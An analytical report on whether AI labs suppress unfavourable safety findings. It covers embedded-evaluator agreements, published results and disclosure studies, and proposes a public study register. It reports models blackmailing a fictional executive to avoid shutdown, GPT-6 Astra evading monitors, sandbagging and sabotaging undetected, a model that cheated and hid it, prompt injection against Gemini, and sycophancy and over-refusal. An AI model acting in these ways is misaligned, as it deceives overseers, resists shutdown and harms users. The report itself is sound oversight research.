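In September Altman promised that OpenAI would match the access Anthropic gives outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it gave assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

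Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

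Press accounts differ in how they describe what OpenAI can withhold from Apollo. Mother Jones reports that the company may withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", but does not mention any safeguard against withholding unfavourable findings. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article, lists the same three grounds but adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it could look bad.

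Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, supports the second account. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under the agreement, OpenAI cannot give embarrassment as its reason for asking Apollo to remove evidence, but it can still ask Apollo to remove embarrassing evidence that is also confidential. Most evidence from inside a lab is confidential. For example, Apollo might conclude that training had rewarded a model for deceiving its supervisors, and then have to leave out the training records that prove it. The agreement protects Apollo's conclusions much better than the evidence for them, which makes the conclusions easier for a company to dispute.

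The rules on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees have a clearer rule after the dispute over the dismissed researchers' contacts with evaluators, but an engineer is unlikely to complain to evaluators about her managers if the company has to hear about the conversation first.

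Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation "employee attestation" and lists it among the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a test after seeing the early results. If no log or document records the decision, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot disclose what the engineer said.

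This clause guards against publishing gossip, and a good journalist would also want a second source. But a journalist would not normally let the accused company decide whether the second source counts. Cases of commercial steering often rest on employees' memories, so the clause restricts the kind of evidence that most of the earlier allegations lacked.

Transluce's pilot is shorter, with six weeks on site from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

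The agreement goes further than redaction by forbidding Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will have access to at least one. If it found that such a model deceived its testers in a tenth of attempts, for instance, the public report could not include the figure. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears unresolved disagreements about access and redactions. The committee could act on the result, but it is part of OpenAI's governance.

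METR's new work will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR wrote at the time that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

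Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for the work, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

The table sets out the arrangements under which evaluators have described their right to publish.

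| Assessment | Access | Company's control over publication | May the evaluator disclose cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, June 2026) | Model, raw reasoning and written answers | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR disclosed the approval rule and said its conclusions had not changed |
| Frontier Risk Report (METR, May 2026) | Best internal models and non-public information from four companies | Companies approved their own non-public information but not the report | Yes, but METR noted only cuts it thought highly relevant |
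| Hugging Face attack (METR and Redwood, August 2026) | Six days on site | OpenAI redacted non-public information | The evaluators said that no other important material was missing |
| OpenAI's monitoring (METR and Redwood, October 2026) | Internal code, documents and some staff | Public summary only, with redactions | Not independently |
| Anthropic's highest tier (METR) | Employee-like, without customer data or privileged documents | No approval, but certain redactions | Yes, and it may question them publicly |
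| OpenAI pilot (Apollo) | Six people for four months; selected models and staff | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |
| OpenAI pilot (Transluce) | Six weeks; a few models and selected internal tests | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

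Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who helped discover the agents' activity on the German wiki, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access to Slack matters because people explain their reasons there, as Kwon did in his message to the economists. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

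### Whether dependence on access softens the results

The need for access to unreleased models, which these nonprofits cannot get elsewhere, probably puts more pressure on them than money does. METR credits donors with helping it to hire, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. METR admits that its need for access affected its judgement in the Frontier Risk Report, and METR and Redwood said something similar about their Hugging Face report. These admissions are credible because evaluators have little to gain from making them.

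Yet OpenAI kept working with METR after several unwelcome reports. In June METR described a model that cheated and hid it, in August it helped document the Hugging Face attack, and in October it reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR in November. The new assessment is narrower than METR wanted, but general caution at OpenAI explains the limits at least as well as punishment does, since Transluce also received less than employee-level access.

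OpenAI needed the evaluators too. It had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and ITPro reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Dropping METR then would have looked like an attempt to hide something. A lab under less scrutiny could much more easily end an agreement with a troublesome evaluator, or keep the agreement but give a less critical competitor more time, more staff interviews and the next unreleased model.

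METR's published criticisms make it unlikely that its agreements generally suppress unfavourable findings. They are weaker evidence about milder effects, such as METR not asking a question or choosing not to make a comparison. A serious finding could have been left out of the Frontier Risk Report only if METR badly misjudged its importance or made a false statement about redactions. Both seem unlikely, given how openly METR described its other compromises.

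Researchers with no agreement avoid these pressures but see much less. OpenAI had no contractual right to edit what Von Arx and Slade Byrd wrote about the German wiki, but they could not have studied an unreleased model that way. Transluce's pilot may eventually offer a better check, because its findings will have both a complete and a public version. An investigator who obtained the complete version could compare the two and see what OpenAI had removed.

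## Unfavourable findings the labs published, and what can be counted

Labs as well as outside evaluators have published unfavourable findings about frontier models, and some of the labs' results made their own products look unsafe. The labs that published these results do not bury every unfavourable finding, though they might still bury the most costly ones. It therefore matters what each finding was about, when it came out and whom it might have put off.

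### Warnings about what AI might do

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. One was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had begun selling the month before. In the best-known test, the model could read and send a company's email. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair.

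Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96% of test runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a variant of the test, Claude blackmailed an executive in 55% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

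Anthropic had already published a similar result when it could still hurt the company. The system card released when Claude Opus 4 went on sale described a test in which the model tried blackmail 84% of the time. This is good evidence that Anthropic lets its researchers publish alarming results about Claude, as its staff had promised Carlini. But the finding concerns what an AI agent might one day do in an unusual situation, and doesn't show that Claude was harming paying customers.

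A more recent disclosure concerns a released model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, lists the seven most important things to know about Astra's safety. The fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

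OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that it found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

The unfavourable finding weakens this favourable one. A model would receive fewer flags if it misbehaved less or if it hid its misbehaviour better. OpenAI's caveat about instructed hiding makes the first explanation more likely but does not rule out the second. Readers can weigh the two explanations only because OpenAI published both results together. If it had left out the fifth point, the figure for flags would have looked much more reassuring than it is.

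OpenAI wrote in its overview that monitorability "has decreased". The model card describes a "substantial decrease" and "significantly lower" monitorability across most lengths of output, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Dropping "substantial" from the document that more people will read looks like mild softening. However, the overview describes the successful evasion in some detail, and anyone could read the stronger version on the same day.

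OpenAI may also have had little choice about disclosing the problem, because The Information had reported it two days earlier. The leak cannot explain the whole disclosure, since OpenAI could hardly have run its monitoring tests in two days, but it might have affected how prominently the company presented the results.

### Findings about harm to users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both. The first used data from real customers and emphasised people who talk to the chatbot aloud in its Advanced Voice Mode. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the chatbot calling someone "honey", so that no employee had to read them. The researchers also followed about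 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months and received 4,076 replies to a survey.

The second study was a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers assigned them different versions of the chatbot and different instructions, then measured changes in loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

Most people in both studies used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways. The heaviest users, roughly the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with others. The results for voice were mixed. Voice users did better than people who typed, after the researchers controlled for time spent, but those who used the chatbot for longer or were lonely when the trial began did worse.

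The finding about heavy use is a correlation, even in the trial, because the researchers could assign participants a voice but participants largely decided how long to talk. Heavy use might make people dependent, or people who are already struggling might talk to ChatGPT more. OpenAI could have used that uncertainty as a reason not to publish, but its staff co-authored a paper reporting possible harm to its paying customers, when ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users.

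Publishing the research did not mean that OpenAI acted on it at once: the update that flattered users came out a month later.

The most comparable example from Google DeepMind is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025). In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or message that an AI assistant will read. If a user asks Gemini to summarise her email, for example, a planted message might tell it to send her passport number to a stranger. DeepMind's researchers ran repeated automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 and found that several defences that had worked against simple attacks became much less effective once the attacker adapted to them.

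The finding concerns a specific danger to people using a Google product, and Google published it a month after the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was reluctant to release unflattering work. But the paper also presents the better-defended Gemini 2.5, so Google reported an improvement along with the problem. The paper also doesn't compare Gemini with GPT-4. The anonymous employee's allegation was about a paper with that kind of comparison, which DeepMind could have blocked while approving this one.

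In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published the resulting comparisons on 27 August.

- Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than Claude to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack or making drugs. It judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models overall.
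- OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more false answers.
- Anthropic also reported that models from both companies sometimes flattered users excessively, even to the point of going along with delusions.

These results would help a customer choose between products. A hospital might prefer Claude if it is more worried about false answers, or o3 if it is more worried about refusals. The exchange also shows that two rivals can publish each other's flaws without falling out. DeepMind supposedly feared a falling-out over its paper on ChatGPT. But OpenAI and Anthropic each knew that the other was about to publish about it, so both had a reason to be polite. The timing also reduced the results' commercial effect. By the end of August, OpenAI had released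 GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, so both companies had already started to replace the tested models.

### The objection that danger sells

Sceptics explain much of this candour as advertising. A company that warns that its model might blackmail an executive is also telling investors that the model can understand office politics and make a plan. On this view, publishing an alarming result is no evidence of how the company treats findings that would cost it money.

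The objection fits some disclosures very well. OpenAI's first point in its overview of Astra is that the model has reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a serious warning, but it also describes a capability that a security company would want to buy.

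News of Astra's design had a similar double effect. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly before it writes anything. In its headline, Fortune (2026) described the architecture as more efficient and reported that it had alarmed safety experts. Several of them were worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. A customer who accepted this argument would have a reason to support regulation but little reason to avoid Astra.

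If labs published only the dangers that helped them commercially, their papers would describe frightening abilities and leave out dull defects. The table shows how far the five findings fit that pattern.

| Finding | When the lab published it | Does it suggest a powerful model? | Who might hesitate to buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude tries blackmail | Partly at launch, fully a month later | Yes | Companies giving an agent access to their email |
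| Heavy ChatGPT users show signs of dependence | While the product was on sale | Only in the sense that people want to use it | Parents, schools and lonely users |
| Gemini obeys hidden instructions | With a better-defended version | No | Anyone who lets it read private messages |
| Claude refuses questions; o3 gives false answers | After newer models had come out | No | Businesses that need reliable facts |
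| Astra is harder to monitor | At launch | Partly, since it can evade monitors | Companies that must supervise their agents |

The findings on Gemini and on factual accuracy don't fit the objection, because obeying a stranger's email or refusing to answer a question doesn't make an assistant look impressive. Astra's drop in monitorability fits it only partly. Evading a monitor takes skill, but a bank that wants to run AI agents needs to know what they are doing, and OpenAI reported that this had become harder. The bank could stay with GPT-5.6 Sol or go to a competitor.

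These findings may deter customers less than they seem likely to. The paper that reported Claude's blackmail rate also found that Gemini and GPT-4.1 did much the same, and a flaw shared by the whole industry does each company less commercial harm than a flaw of its own. None of these studies measured whether anybody cancelled a subscription.

Anthropic's blackmail tests also support its long-standing argument that AI is dangerous and needs rules. This doesn't mean the work was dishonest, but Anthropic probably found the paper easy to approve. A harder test of its willingness to publish would be a finding that embarrassed the company and offered no wider lesson, such as Claude giving worse medical advice than competing models.

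The sceptics' explanation therefore fits some of the published dangers, but not all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each approved at least one finding that gave customers a reason for caution and did little to advertise the model. This is strong evidence that the labs don't block all unfavourable findings. It is much weaker evidence about whether they withhold some, because all five findings passed review and any rejected papers are not available for comparison.

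### Counting papers

Researchers have tried to replace examples with counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model sorted the papers by subject and identified 1,178 on safety or reliability. When a paper had authors at several institutions, each received credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

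Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to the risks of AI in actual use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and false answers. About 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. Only six company papers dealt with effects on users' behaviour. The researchers found no papers from companies or universities on addiction or on forming relationships with chatbots.

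The gap between the companies' 4% and the universities' 6% is small. With credit shared out, the companies had 1,527 papers, of which 67 matched. At the universities' rate, about 93 would have matched, so the apparent shortfall is about 26 papers across five companies in just over five years. The companies devoted a larger share of their research to safety in general, 16% compared with the universities' 12%.

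Strauss and colleagues think commercial motives partly explain why companies neglect harm in use. They also blame a belief among many AI researchers that future catastrophe matters more than present problems. A researcher at Anthropic who runs blackmail tests instead of studying lonely users may have chosen what she considers the greater danger. The universities' low figure needs a further explanation, since academics have no chatbot to sell. They lack access to the companies' records of conversations, which makes it hard to study how people use a chatbot.

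The method also misses some relevant work. The OpenAI and MIT research on emotional reliance appeared at the very end of the period, and the search for behavioural papers would probably have missed it anyway. The search terms included "addictive", "sycophancy" and "persuasion", while the paper's abstract refers to "dependence" and "emotional well-being". More importantly, the count leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, where the companies put many of their unfavourable results, so it would not have included Claude's 84% blackmail rate at launch.

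Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This fits the accounts of stricter approval there, but it fits equally well with DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the maker of Gemini, since engineers busy with a product write fewer papers. DeepMind still published more safety papers over the whole period than any university in the sample.

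### Counting disclosures

Two other studies counted what companies disclose about each model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They gave 0 for no mention of a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

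Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison exaggerates the difference because of how the sample was collected. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, but they included a developer's report whenever the developer released a model. A developer that evaluated bias thoroughly and ignored the other six subjects would still have a low average.

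Changes in a company's own reporting over time are more informative. Meta reported in detail on bias and harm for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. A company that once published its emissions evidently knows how to measure them, so a lack of methods cannot explain why it stopped. The overall trend is uneven, though, with the average for new models rising from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third.

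Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers, without naming them or their employers. One person from a for-profit company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". The same person said that companies often run an evaluation only if it helps a product's adoption, affects business figures or if regulators require it.

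These are unusually direct statements of a commercial motive from people inside the industry, but they do not prove a case of withholding. The interviewees might work for small developers, and they describe general habits without identifying a particular result. A company that reports nothing on emissions may have measured them and withheld the figure, or may never have measured them. Other interviewees gave innocent reasons for the gaps, such as too few staff and the lack of good tests for bias.

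*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information about their main model and its use. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024.

That fall is hard to interpret because only 9 of the 100 questions were the same as the year before, 55 were new, and the researchers had deliberately made several of the others stricter. The set of companies had also changed. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also urges caution about the comparison. Participation is a simpler measure. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the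 researchers collected its information themselves.

The index also shows that companies report their models' capabilities more readily than the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed capability tests. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders enough material to repeat its tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while reports of risks might invite lawsuits.

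The two studies rank the main frontier labs in almost opposite ways.

| Lab | Risk questions answered (Wan and colleagues, out of 5) | Average detail on social impacts (Reuel and colleagues, out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.74 |
| Google | 1 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1 | 1.18 |

The two results differ partly because Reuel and colleagues averaged over many models, including old ones from Meta's more open years, while the index covers only one recent model from each company. Reuel and colleagues also excluded subjects such as biological weapons, on which Anthropic and OpenAI report a good deal. Anyone who wants to show that a particular lab is secretive could therefore choose whichever measure supports that claim.

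In July 2026, no company received more than a C+ in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier commitments. The grades cover promises and practices and do not show whether a lab withholds unfavourable findings, since a lab could break a promise about safeguards and still publish all its results.

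### Two labs with the same public record

Counting published work more carefully would not reveal whether labs withhold studies, because the number of withheld studies would still be unknown.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Studies finished | 100 | 80 |
| Favourable results | 60 | 60 |
| Unfavourable results | 40 | 20 |
| Unfavourable results hidden | 20 | 0 |
| Favourable results published | 60 | 60 |
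| Unfavourable results published | 20 | 20 |

Alder and Birch each publish 80 studies, 20 of them unfavourable. Birch publishes all its unfavourable findings, but Alder withholds half of its own, so 40% of Alder's studies were actually unfavourable. A customer who read every paper from both labs would conclude that their products were equally safe, and a journalist looking for signs of censorship would find 20 unfavourable papers at each. Alder could even cite its 20 as proof of its openness.

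A lab that publishes all its unfavourable results can also be wrongly suspected of hiding some. Suppose a third lab, Cedar, makes a safer model, finishes 80 studies and gets only 5 unfavourable results, all of which it publishes. Critics might accuse Cedar of hiding something because its record contains far less bad news than Alder's. The share of unfavourable papers depends on how safe the product is, how hard the researchers look for faults and how much the lab withholds, and counting the papers cannot separate these causes.

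### A public register of studies

Labs could supply the missing number by registering each study before they began it. Each entry would give the question, the model, the measurement, the number of tests and a reporting deadline. The lab would later have to add the result or explain why there was none. Alder's register would then show 100 entries and 80 results, while Birch's would show 80 of each.

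Outsiders would still not know what Alder's 20 missing studies had found. They could calculate that between 20% and 40% of its studies were unfavourable, depending on how many of the missing ones were. More usefully, they could ask about each missing study. An unexplained gap would not prove a commercial motive, but outsiders would know which studies were missing. Most of the allegations about blocked papers did not identify specific studies.

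Medicine has shown that unpublished findings can be counted. To sell a new medicine in the United States, drug companies must submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those had been published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 had not been published, 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive, and only three had been published as unfavourable.

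The comparison showed that some results had been withheld and others softened, because the agency held the original plans and results. Of the trials published in journals, 94% looked positive, and someone reading only the journals could not have known that the true figure was about half.

Safety research at AI labs would be harder to register than drug trials. A trial lasts months and involves patients, so it is hard to run secretly, whereas an engineer can test a model in an afternoon. Alder could try 20 quick experiments, see which looked good and register only those, and its register would be as clean as Birch's. Inspectors with access to the lab's computer records might notice, but the public would not.

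A register would also miss unplanned discoveries, such as the agents on the German wiki, and studies that managers never allowed to begin. Blocking a study may be the easiest way to avoid bad news about jobs or emotional reliance. Readers could find a changed number or a dropped measurement by comparing the paper with its original entry, but the register would do little about softer wording or an unfavourable result placed late in the paper.

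Labs could fairly object that an entry about a new model might tell rivals that the model exists, and that a detailed plan for a weapons test could be dangerous in itself. An independent body could keep such entries sealed until the launch and publish only how many there were. Readers could still use that count to tell Alder's 100 studies from Birch's 80.

Honest labs also abandon studies, for instance because a test is faulty or a newer model has made the study pointless. A register should allow for such reasons so that careful researchers don't look guilty, but it would be useless if it accepted any reason. The deadline for reporting should also be short, because a lab that could leave a study "in progress" for a year might not have to report until it had stopped selling the model.

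Registering every experiment would be impractical because labs run automated tests constantly. A sensible start would be to register the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to launch. OpenAI already compiles the results of these tests into a written report for its Safety Advisory Group, so it could file the plan for each test before running it.
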